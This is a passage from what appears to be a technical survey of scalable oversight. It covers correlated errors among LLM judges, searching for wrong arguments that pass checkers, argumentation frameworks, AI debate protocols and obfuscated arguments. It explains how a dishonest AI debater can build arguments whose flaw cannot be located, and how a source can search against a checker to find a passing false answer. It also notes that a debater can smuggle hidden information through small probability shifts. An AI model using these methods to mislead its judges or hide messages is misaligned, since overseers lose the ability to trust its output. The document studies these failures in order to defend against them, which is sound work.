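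We can express shared error as the number of independent judges that would provide the same information. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate this number as n / (1 + (n − 1)c), where n is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. They tested ten judges, five open-weight models with two prompts each, on pairs of responses where the better one was known. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

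Stronger models shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

Independent judges still need to be accurate. A majority of those three judges was right on 93% of the pairs, compared with 60% for the ten weaker ones (counting ties as wrong). The formula describes how much random error averages out, not how often the majority is right. But because the three judges' errors are correlated, their agreement doesn't show that the chance of error is tiny. Three independent judges who are each wrong 8% of the time would all be wrong on about one pair in 2,000, and these three were wrong together far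 more often.

It is less clear whether choosing judges from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier judges from the same provider (0.40) and from different ones (0.42). Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language-model judges and cheaper, faster decision models make many of the same errors.

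### Blind sampling and deliberate search

The calculations so far assume blind sampling, in which the source writes its candidates without regard to what the checker will accept. A source that can predict the checker's verdicts, for example by running its own copy, can write 100 wrong arguments and submit one that passes. The judge sees only that argument and has no sign that there were others. The checker accepts 5% of ordinary wrong arguments, but it will accept almost every wrong argument this source submits.

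Adding checks lengthens the search for a wrong argument that passes them, but doesn't prevent it. If three independent checks each accept 5% of wrong arguments, on average one wrong argument in 8,000 passes all three. A source that can test its arguments against all three checks beforehand needs to try about 24,000 wrong arguments for a 95% chance of finding one that passes, which is feasible for a language model. Someone who chooses the evidence that goes into a heuristic estimate can bias it in a similar way.

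Training on a checker's verdicts can have the same effect without explicit search. Stroebl and colleagues found that more blind sampling eventually stops improving success. They distinguish this from earlier work by Gao and colleagues (2022), who found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can lower true performance.

As with spot checks, a partial defence is to choose the tests at random only after the source has submitted its argument. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a bound for this. Suppose every wrong candidate would pass a single random test with probability at most 1/3, and the judge goes by the majority of N tests. Then the chance of any false acceptance in M decisions stays below δ if N is odd and at least 18 ln(M/δ). The number of tests needed per decision therefore grows slowly with the number of decisions. For a 1% risk, it is 209 for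 a thousand decisions and 333 for a million.

The limit of 1/3 has to hold for every wrong candidate, not just for an average one. An argument that exploits a shared blind spot passes nearly every test, no matter how late the judge picks the tests, and a source that searches will look for such an argument. An experiment on blindly sampled errors cannot establish the limit, because it may miss the few arguments that break it.

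The judge can also save work when the candidates are built from the same parts. The caffeine review in the opening section involved twenty yes-or-no choices, so it had 1,048,576 possible versions. A judge who tests whole versions and rejects 1,000 of them still has 1,047,576 left. But if each choice has a right answer that the judge can check separately, 20 checks are enough to find the version that gets them all right. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) proves that M checks of the parts identify the correct one of 2^M candidates. The method fails if the choices can't be judged one at a time, for example if the right cut-off in weeks depends on the statistical model.

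### Arguments that attack one another

Candidate answers compete with each other, but a judge can consider each separately. Objections are different, because whether an objection succeeds depends on the replies to it, and on the replies to those. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave the standard model of this situation. An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others. It ignores what the arguments are about. Consider four arguments about caffeine:

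- A: Caffeine improves learning, because students who took it in the trials got better exam results.
- B: The students who went without it were regular users suffering from withdrawal, so the trials show only that withdrawal is harmful.
- C: According to questionnaires, few of the students were regular users, so any saliva tests that suggest otherwise are unreliable.
- D: According to saliva tests, most of the students were regular users, so the questionnaires are unreliable.

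B attacks A, C attacks B, and C and D attack each other. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A set is admissible if none of its members attack each other and it defends all of them. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. It represents a position someone could defend against every objection in the framework.

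This framework has two preferred extensions, {A, C} and {B, D}. In the first, C counters both B and D. In the second, D counters C, which leaves nothing to defend A against B. Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Coherence in Finite Argument Systems*, distinguish two standards of acceptance. An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one preferred extension, so someone can reasonably believe it. It is sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. Here A is credulously but not sceptically accepted.

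Now add an argument E, that the questionnaires asked about coffee but not about tea or energy drinks. E attacks C, and nothing attacks E. The status of A changes each time the judge hears one more argument:

| Arguments heard | Preferred extensions | Status of A |
|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | accepted |
| A, B | {B} | rejected |
| A, B, C | {A, C} | accepted |
| A, B, C, D | {A, C} and {B, D} | open |
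| A, B, C, D, E | {B, D, E} | rejected |

A judge can settle some frameworks quickly by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, rejecting whatever those arguments attack, and repeating with the arguments that remain. With all five arguments, the judge accepts E, rejects C, accepts D and B, and rejects A. With only the first four, the judge cannot start this way because each argument has an attacker. The judge must instead compare sets of arguments, and 100 arguments form 2¹⁰⁰ sets.

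No known method avoids this growth in the worst case. Deciding whether an argument is credulously accepted is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. If the answer is "yes", a prover can show this by giving the judge an admissible set that contains the argument, which is easy to check. Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding sceptical acceptance is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that most theorists believe is harder than NP. Questions in this class have the form "for every x, is there a y?" Here, the judge has to know whether every admissible set can be extended to one that includes the argument, and there is no known short proof even when the answer is "yes".

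Partial help from a trusted adviser may not make the problem easy. *On Concise Encodings of Preferred Extensions* considers a judge who already knows which arguments are credulously accepted and must decide whether a given set is a preferred extension. This is still coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as any question whose "no" answers have short proofs. *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes*, by Dunne and Bench-Capon, studies disputes in which each side replies to the other's latest argument. Such a dispute can need exponentially many moves to show that an argument cannot be defended.

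These results concern a judge who has the complete list of arguments and attacks. A judge who has heard only some of the objections faces a further problem, because judging those correctly can still lead to the wrong verdict on the full set. In the example, a judge who stops after C has good reason to accept A, but accepting A is wrong given the full set.

Hearing a random sample of objections helps only a little, because a small sample will probably miss a single decisive one, just as spot checks miss a single wrong step. The judge therefore needs someone who will search for the strongest objection and has a reason to present it. Even when this produces the right verdict, many different correct arguments can support that verdict, and the debaters still choose which of them the judge sees (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*).

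## Debates settled by checking one disputed step

Debate gives an opponent a reason to look for the strongest objection, because finding it wins the debate. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then picks the winner. Developers would train both debaters through self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did.

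### One path through the tree

Suppose two debaters are arguing about where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about other considerations, such as beaches or the weather in February, and neither debater may switch to a different line of argument. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was already a good enough objection to Alaska.

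All the statements the debaters could make form a tree. With ten possible statements at every turn, a debate of 20 statements could go 10²⁰ ways, and the judge hears one of them. That one is informative because each debater chose the branch best for their own side. Similarly, someone who barely knows Go can get a good idea of which of two professionals is stronger from the final score of one game. The debate is informative only if both sides argue well. If Bob overlooks the best objection to Alaska, the judge learns nothing about that objection from Alice's win.

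The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. They tested a small version on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier given only a few pixels, which the debaters chose but could not alter. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

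### Why a quick judge can settle PSPACE questions

The theoretical case for debate comes from formulas in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. One example, with variables that can each be true or false, is the claim that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z for which "x or y" is true and z differs from y. Alice defends the claim, so she chooses x and z, and Bob chooses y. She makes x true, waits for Bob to choose y, and then gives z the opposite value. The judge puts the three values into the formula and finds that it holds, whichever value Bob chose.

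Now suppose Alice has to choose z before Bob chooses y. The claim is now that some x and z work for every y, which is false. Bob wins by giving y the same value as z. In both debates, the judge only has to evaluate the formula once. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values, but the judge still reads only 100 values, one for each variable.

A standard procedure turns any PSPACE question into a formula of this kind whose length is polynomial in the question's length. A polynomial-time judge can therefore settle any PSPACE question if both debaters play perfectly. The number of turns has to grow with the question's length, because a fixed number is enough only for smaller classes of questions. For example, two turns are enough to decide whether an argument is sceptically accepted in an argumentation framework. The objector names an admissible set, and the defender extends it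 to an admissible set that contains the argument.

Irving and colleagues also show how a debate could settle the number of primes below some large number. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must also say how many are below 8. If she correctly says four, she is committed to three from 8 to 15, and Bob points to that range. She splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to the upper range. She then claims one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob again points to the upper range, and Alice must name either 14 or 15 as prime. The judge tests the number she names and finds that it isn't prime.

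If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, so Alice can't escape by splitting the numbers differently. For the primes below 2²⁰⁰, the debate takes 200 halvings, and the judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test one number for primality. But the debaters must know the correct counts. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or about 10³⁰ steps when n is 200.

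The theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited computation, so it does not account for how much they need. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect trained models to solve every PSPACE problem. They think the results show that human supervision need not limit a debate system, so the limits would come from the models and their training.

### Cross-examination

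A debater who answers questions about an enormous argument can change the details to suit each question. Suppose a short program describes a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points by computing, for any two points, whether a line joins them. Alice claims that every point can be coloured red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This is an NEXP question, since the colouring that would prove her right is exponentially long. If Bob asks for the colours of two joined points, Alice can always name two different colours, even if her claim is false, because nothing makes her give a point the same colour when he asks about it again.

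Cross-examination prevents this by letting one debater question independent copies of the other. Bob asks one copy of Alice for the colour of one point and another copy for the colour of a second point. Neither copy is shown his other questions, so each answer can depend only on the point it was asked about. If copies always give the same answer to the same question, their answers define a single colouring of the whole network. When Alice's claim is false, that colouring has at least one line between two points of the same colour. Bob finds such a line, and the judge needs only two answers to see that its ends have the same colour.

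Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit them with extending debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Cross-examination is easy to arrange with language models, because a developer can run several copies of the same model or delete the earlier messages before asking the next question. But Bob still needs unlimited computation, since he may have to search all 2¹⁰⁰ points to find the clash.

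### Debaters with limited computation

When computation is limited, the dishonest side may have the advantage. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe obfuscated arguments, which a dishonest debater can produce quickly but an honest one might need exponential time to refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate in 2023 to guarantee that an honest debater with feasible resources can win, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computation. The basic protocol has three steps:

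1. Alice writes out the full transcript of a computation that supports her answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, together with the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only that step and those entries, asks at most one question of human judgement, and decides whether the step is correct. Alice wins if it is, and Bob wins if it isn't.

In the caffeine review, Bob might point to the line where Alice excludes study 41 for being too short. The judge then reads the six-week rule and the length Alice recorded. If she recorded eight weeks, the exclusion is wrong and Bob wins. If she recorded four but the study ran for eight, Bob should instead point to the line where she recorded the length.

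An honest Alice wins because every step in her transcript is correct, so Bob has no error to point to. If her answer is false, at least one step doesn't follow from the entries it depends on. Bob finds that step by running the computation himself and comparing the results. Because Bob does the searching, the judge makes only one check, whereas random spot checks took 950 checks for a 95% chance of finding one wrong step among 1,000.

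For a computation of T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T. The factor of log T comes from tracking positions in the transcript. The judge's time is proportional to l log T, where l is the length of one question to human judgement. The number of such questions does not depend on the transcript's length. The protocol still works when human judgement is a black box.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a halving protocol that resembles the debate about primes but doesn't need cross-examination. Alice gives a snapshot of the computer's memory halfway through the computation, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the half Bob picks until a single step remains. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The judge reads every snapshot, so the protocol suits computations that need little memory.

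The same approach works when Alice also has to come up with the plan. She writes a plan for answering the question about caffeine, justifies each part, and then follows it. Bob can object to any step of the justification or the execution.

In theory, self-play training favours honest answers because the debater with the correct answer has a winning strategy and enough computation to run it. After training, Irving and colleagues (2018) would let the system answer without a debate, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) would still run the debate, but without people, and trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

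These debates depend on an honest opponent who can find the error. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out that two models may differ in capability and that both may be untruthful, and it develops protocols with a single prover instead.

### When people give different answers

In the version of the protocol for noisy judgement, Alice states a probability at each step instead of a definite answer. If three quarters of raters would call a study clearly flawed, she should state 0.75.

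The debaters then generate a random number together to decide which answer goes into the transcript. If Alice chose the answers herself, she could state every probability correctly and still write down whichever answers helped her. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 through a copy that has not seen the other's number. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. Because 0.33 is below 0.75, the transcript records the study as flawed. If the result were 0.90, the transcript would record it as sound. The result is uniformly random if either debater chooses honestly, so the other debater can't bias it.

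Bob can stop the debate at any step and object to the probability Alice stated. If the step depends on human judgement, the judge asks many raters and compares their average answer with Alice's probability. Alice wins if the two are close enough, and Bob wins otherwise. If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the final entry in the transcript.

An error of 1/T in the probability at each of T steps may be too small for a judge to detect, but together these errors could still change the final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to satisfy a Lipschitz condition. If no probability changes by more than δ, the chance that the computation ends in "yes" must change by at most Kδ, where K measures the computation's sensitivity to these errors.

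A plan that asks one question and reports the answer has K = 1. K is about 2 for a majority vote over 101 studies, each of which raters would approve with probability 0.9. K is close to 100 if 100 criteria must all hold and raters almost always say that each does.

The costs of the three protocols are as follows, leaving out constant factors. S is the amount of memory the computation uses.

| Protocol | Each honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
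|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Full transcript | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Full transcript with noisy judgement | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

In the last row, the number of questions doesn't depend on T, so it is constant if K is. But the constant factor is very large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150K, rounded up, and have the judge draw 192d² log 100 samples, where the logarithm is natural. For K = 1:

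- d = 150
- samples = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

At a minute per answer, settling a single disputed step would take about 166 years of full-time work. The number of answers grows with K², to about 80 million for K = 2 and 200 billion for K = 100.

The judge needs so many answers because the margin is narrow. For K = 1, Alice loses if her figure differs from the raters' average by 1/600 or more. If she states 75%, the judge has to distinguish 75% from about 75.2%. The proof requires the average to be within 1/1,200 of the true share 98% of the time. About two million answers would be enough for that by the normal approximation, but the proof uses a loose bound that increases the total.

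Many tasks would need fewer human answers without a debate. People could make all the judgement calls in the caffeine review with 3,000 answers, while settling one dispute with the paper's constants would take more than 6,000 times as many. Even when K = 1, the protocol is sure to save human judgement only on plans that need more than 19.9 million answers. It also guarantees only that the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Reducing the risk of a wrong verdict to one in a thousand would take about 230 repetitions.

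Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked the main theorem in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The Lean proof uses different constants from the paper, and the team advises readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version. That version takes its random numbers from an outside source, so it doesn't verify the debaters' coin-flipping. According to the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the proof covers correctness and the number of questions put to human judgement, but not yet memory use. Irving (2023) called the paper "just a baby step" in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*.

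Holland and colleagues show that the margin for error also lets a debater shift its probabilities by amounts too small to affect the verdict, and that over many rounds the debater can use these shifts to convey information unrelated to the question.

### How many bits the judge has to read

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced Debate Query Complexity. For a given yes-or-no function, it is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate combined, to reach the right verdict on every input.

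The first upper bound on how many bits the judge must read applies to functions computed by a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits by a simple rule such as AND or OR. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates, and then reads three more bits, the gate's value and its two inputs. The total is at most log₂(size) + 3 bits.

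For a circuit of one million gates, Bob's pointer takes about 20 bits, so the judge reads about 23 bits in total. For a trillion gates, the total is about 43 bits.

Another bound uses the circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Suppose the last gate is an AND and Alice says it outputs 0. If she is right, at least one of its inputs is 0, so she points to one. If that input comes from an OR gate and Bob says the gate outputs 1, he points to one of its inputs that he says is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original question, which the judge reads. The judge reads at most depth + 1 bits, or 21 for a circuit of depth 20. If a million gates form a single chain, this bound is useless, and the judge does better with the full list of gate values.

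If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. For example, suppose the question has one million bits and the judge reads 19, choosing each one based on the values of the earlier ones. The judge can then reach at most 524,287 different positions across all possible debates, so some bits of the question are never read, even though changing one of them could change the answer. Choosing positions at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits if the judge may err no more than a third of the time.

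In their main result, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the functions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is like PSPACE, except that the computer also receives a polynomial-length string of advice, which may depend on the length of the question but not on its content.

The proof that every such function needs only O(log n) bits applies the same method to the judge's own work. Irving and colleagues had already shown that a polynomial-time judge can settle PSPACE questions by debate. Alice also writes out every step of that judge's computation, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. A new judge checks only that step.

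In the other direction, a judge who reads at most a log₂ n bits, for some constant a, can reach fewer than nᵃ positions. The debaters can leave out the rounds this judge would never read, which makes the debate polynomially long. The advice is a table of which bit to read next.

The number of queries needed depends on how complicated the judging is, because the theorem allows any constant multiple of log n. If the original judge's computation takes a circuit of n³ gates, the bound for a million-bit question is about 63 bits, which is still very few. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that a question of that length needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is.

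It would be hard to prove that any particular NP problem needs many more bits than the lower bound. A proof that a problem needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that it needs a circuit of at least 8n gates. The most gates anyone has proved necessary for an explicit problem is about 5n.

### What the count leaves out

The million-gate debate involves far more than 23 bits, because Alice writes a million gate values and Bob has to find the wrong one. Debate Query Complexity puts no limit on transcript length and assumes both debaters are all-powerful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the logarithmic bound still holds when debaters have limited computation.

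The circuit model also leaves out human judgement. Its judge applies the rule for an AND or OR gate, which takes no expertise. In the caffeine review, the disputed step might be whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The answer is a single bit, yes or no, but the judge may have to read the study to decide which.

Human error matters more when the verdict depends on a single step. A judge who reads all 1,000 steps of a correct argument and wrongly objects to 1% of them will almost always reject it. If Bob chooses which step the judge checks, the judge reads much less, but the risk remains because a dishonest Bob needs only one step that the judge consistently misjudges.

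A dishonest Alice can also exploit the judge's errors. If she chooses a false step that people usually accept, an honest Bob who points to it will lose. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate still works when people answer a limited set of questions wrongly. Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem, because models also make both kinds of error.

### The cost of writing everything out

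Doubly-efficient debate is efficient relative to the length of the human-readable argument, which may be far longer than the AI system's own computation. The judge reads only one step, but Alice has to write the whole argument and Bob has to check it. The 2018 method of repeated halving doesn't require anyone to write out the argument, so the method can cover exponentially long computations, but only if the debaters have unlimited computation.

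*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a reason to expect that a human-readable version exists. The AI system and human judgement both carry out computations, and computer scientists widely assume that one kind of computer can simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. The human-readable version should therefore not be exponentially longer, but even a polynomial increase can make it impractically long, as when 100,000 steps by the AI system become 10 billion in the written argument.

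Alice can expand only the disputed part, but this fails when neither debater knows which step is wrong. In this example, the AI system's computation has 100,000 large steps, and explaining each one to a person takes 100,000 small steps. Alice lists the large steps, Bob points to one, and Alice writes out the explanation of only that step. This takes 200,000 entries instead of 10 billion.

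## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Sometimes the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot say which step to dispute. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in 2020, in experiments where people played the AI systems. Debaters who knew a good deal of physics argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew little. One problem was about what happens to the water level when floating icebergs with different things inside them melt. Others involved a circular train track and a ball on a string. The team accepted only judges who got full marks on a five-question reasoning test but missed at least one easy physics question.

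### Debates between people

In each round, both debaters answered a question and supported their answers by posing and answering sub-questions. One point of disagreement became the question for the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. A debater could give up a small part of their score to choose the next question. An honest debater who knew where the mistake was could do this several times, reach the mistake and win the points back. A dishonest debater who kept doing it to attack a correct argument would find no mistake and would lose.

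Other rules dealt with ambiguous language. In one debate about an iceberg, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one place and the ice with its air bubble in another. When the debater is a model, cross-examination catches this by questioning a copy of the model from earlier in the debate. A person can't be copied, so the rules had a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answer instead.

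Choosing the next question helps a debater only if they know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. In the early splits of such an argument, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by checking every claim.

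The honest arguments were long too. Two honest argument trees had about 30 claims each when less than half of each tree had been written. An honest argument about three icebergs had more than 20 claims, and only one of its branches had reached a claim simple enough to judge. The person who wrote it expected to lose if the judge ruled on one of the claims, because they had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages could support it.

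At the ends of the branches, the debaters differed by at most about four percentage points, with the honest debater giving a claim about a 100% chance of being true and the other giving it 96%. Such small gaps still matter because if 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%. The judge has to settle the disagreement by looking at a single claim.

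The scoring rule rewarded debaters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim 99.9% and the opponent gives it 96%. If the claim is true, the honest debater comes out ahead by ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04 points. If it is false, the honest debater falls behind by ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.7 points. The judge therefore has to be about 98.9% sure that the claim is true before the honest debater comes out ahead on average. Barnes and Christiano wrote that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

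### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano call an argument for a false conclusion obfuscated if it meets four conditions:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
2. A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
3. The argument is so large that a simple search through it is unlikely to find a flaw.
4. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

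The dishonest debater builds such an argument by picking a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends the sub-claim in the same way, and repeats this many times.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

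Alice can then split each assertion again. To defend any claim X, she picks another even-chance statement Y and asserts "Y implies X" and "(Y implies X) implies X". If X is true, so are both assertions. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether Y is true. Each round doubles the number of assertions but leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, each equally likely to be the false one, and after twenty there are more than a million.

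### The factoring example

Some questions about prime numbers have the same structure. A computer can quickly show that a number is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, without finding those factors. For instance, if N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't produce its factors, 7 and 13. For a number with 2,048 binary digits, this kind of test takes about 2,000 squarings, while finding the factors may be far beyond any computer.

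Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a 2048-bit number that is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can run a primality test, so both know the number is composite. Alice claims it is prime anyway. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which she divides the possible factors into many intervals and claims that none contains a factor. If there are a million intervals, at most two of her claims are false, because the number has only two prime factors.

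Bob knows that Alice is lying somewhere, but if he picks an interval at random, his chance of being right is at most two in a million. If he could always name an interval that contains a factor, he could split that interval in half, name the half with the factor, and repeat. After about 2,000 correct answers he would have the factor itself. So reliably finding Alice's lie is as hard as factoring the number, while Alice can write her million claims without knowing anything about the factors.

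Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the two sides' arguments look so different. Bob's case rests on a fairly short proof that the fast test works, so if Alice can't find a mistake in it, there probably isn't one. But Bob's failure to find a factor is almost no evidence that none exists. The physics arguments didn't differ in such an obvious way.

### What the judge sees

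Suppose Alice defends a long argument that depends on every step, and Bob says it contains a flaw he can't locate. The judge has to decide whether the argument is honest or obfuscated.

| | Honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | True | False |
| False steps | None | One or a few |
| What Alice says | A flaw is too unlikely to matter | A flaw is too unlikely to matter |
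| What Bob says | There is a flaw, but I can't say where | There is a flaw, but I can't say where |
| A step picked at random | Always correct | Almost always correct |

The judge can see only the last of these differences, and it is tiny. Suppose the judge initially considers the two cases equally likely, and an obfuscated argument would have one false step in 1,000. Checking a random step and finding it correct raises the probability that the argument is honest from 50% to 50.03%. Checking 100 steps raises it to only 52.6%. A judge who had enough computation to check every step wouldn't need a debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that both debaters could then write out their whole proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human check them.

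The judge could also refuse to accept any argument that might be obfuscated. This preserves soundness but loses completeness, because the judge would reject true conclusions whose only supporting arguments are long and fragile. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes wrote that she had always thought of obfuscation as a problem of completeness.

### From PSPACE down to MA

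The proof that debate can settle PSPACE questions assumes debaters with unlimited computation, who can always find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to P, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class that represents checking a written argument partly by random sampling. Debaters in P can read or write only a polynomial number of steps. If neither knows which part of a larger argument is flawed, they can't direct the judge to the flaw, and random search works only when the argument is small.

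An argument that splits in two at each of 40 levels has about a trillion leaves. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a debate could check such an argument by following one path of 40 steps. That works if Bob knows at every split which half contains the flaw. If he has to guess, and only one leaf is false, he reaches it about once in a trillion debates.

A reader of their post suggested having both debaters write out their full arguments first, so the honest one could quote an unsupported passage from the other's. The reply was that this would work and was close to how debates might run in practice, but it covers only arguments short enough to write down, which is the reason for the limit to MA.

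Debate can still help with an argument too long for a person to read. Training involves so many debates that even random guessing will sometimes hit the flaw in an argument of moderate size. Random guessing, like spot checks, also works on robust arguments. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough.

They are especially concerned about knowledge that comes from experience. A physicist may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable to justify that confidence in steps a layperson can check. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes gave the example of a debater who has learned that conservation of energy usually solves a type of problem better than adding up the forces. In principle, the debater could split all past problems into two halves, claim that the rule worked on each half,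 and invite the opponent to challenge either claim. But a model that has learned a rule in training doesn't keep a record of how well it did on each example, so neither debater could identify which half to dispute.

### The same difficulty in amplification

Barnes and Christiano think obfuscation may also limit iterated amplification, a training method without opposing debaters that Christiano proposed. A person splits a question into parts, passes them to a model trained to imitate people on small tasks, and combines its answers. Developers then train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together. They repeat this, so that each new model learns to answer directly what would otherwise take a larger tree of questions.

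Suppose a person wants to know whether a very large number is prime and asks a million copies of the model to look for a factor in one interval each. Every copy fails to find one and answers "no". At most two of these answers are wrong, but the person combines them and concludes that the number is prime. No one has lied, but the person split the question into parts that the model couldn't answer, and the resulting tree looks much like one built from a good split. According to the discussion below the 2020 post, a supervisor can't always tell the two kinds of tree apart without unpacking the whole tree.

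If the copies were trained to admit that they don't know, the person would avoid the false conclusion but would have no answer. A cautious judge in a debate makes the same trade, giving up completeness for soundness.

### Can a judge learn to recognise them?

Obfuscated arguments might have a recognisable style that a judge could learn to distrust, but two possible signs also appear in honest arguments. One is that the argument isn't the debater's real reason for believing the conclusion. Honest experts often reach an answer through intuition or a shortcut, and then have to set out a longer argument that a layperson can follow. The other is length, and the honest physics arguments were also long and depended on many claims.

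Barnes told Filan that some mechanics arguments looked "a bit fishy" to her, because an argument from energy is generally simpler. In quantum physics, she said, she would have no idea which argument strategies were reasonable. The judges knew less physics than the debaters, so they would be even less able to tell. An expert who finds an argument suspicious also has to explain why, and a feeling that the approach will get messy is hard to defend in a debate. For the same reason, a second debate about whether the first argument is obfuscated, which a reader of the 2020 post suggested, may not help much.

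Alternatively, the honest side could try to show that a competent opponent can answer the sub-questions in its argument. The opponent's failure to point out a flaw would then be good evidence that there isn't one, as with the proof that the fast primality test works. Barnes and Christiano list three ways this can fail. The opponent might not have found a flaw even if there were one, the honest debater might not know whether the opponent would have found it, or might know this only from experience that the judge doesn't share.

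It may also be difficult to build obfuscated arguments on most subjects. A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that the dishonest side must spread a small chance of error over many steps, and that such a lie might soon contradict itself. The reply was that weaker forms of these arguments are common. For example, someone asked for the best design may give the best one found so far, knowing that more work would probably turn up a better one. Bob can expose this by using more computation to find a better design. Factoring is much harder because Bob has nothing to show until he finds a factor.

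### Testing the opponent with planted answers

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving propose a way for Bob to test whether Alice can answer the questions her argument depends on. In the factoring debate, Bob picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes.

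For example, Bob could multiply 89 by 97 and ask whether 8,633 has a factor between 80 and 90. If the copy answers "no", he reveals 89, and the judge confirms it with one division. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, the copy can't work out the answer, but the judge still needs only one division.

Whenever Alice writes out a computation in the proposed protocol, Bob can either point to a step he says is wrong, as in the ordinary protocol, or ask the fresh copy a planted question. If the copy doesn't answer correctly, Bob can make that question the subject of the next round. If it does, he must choose a step from Alice's original computation.

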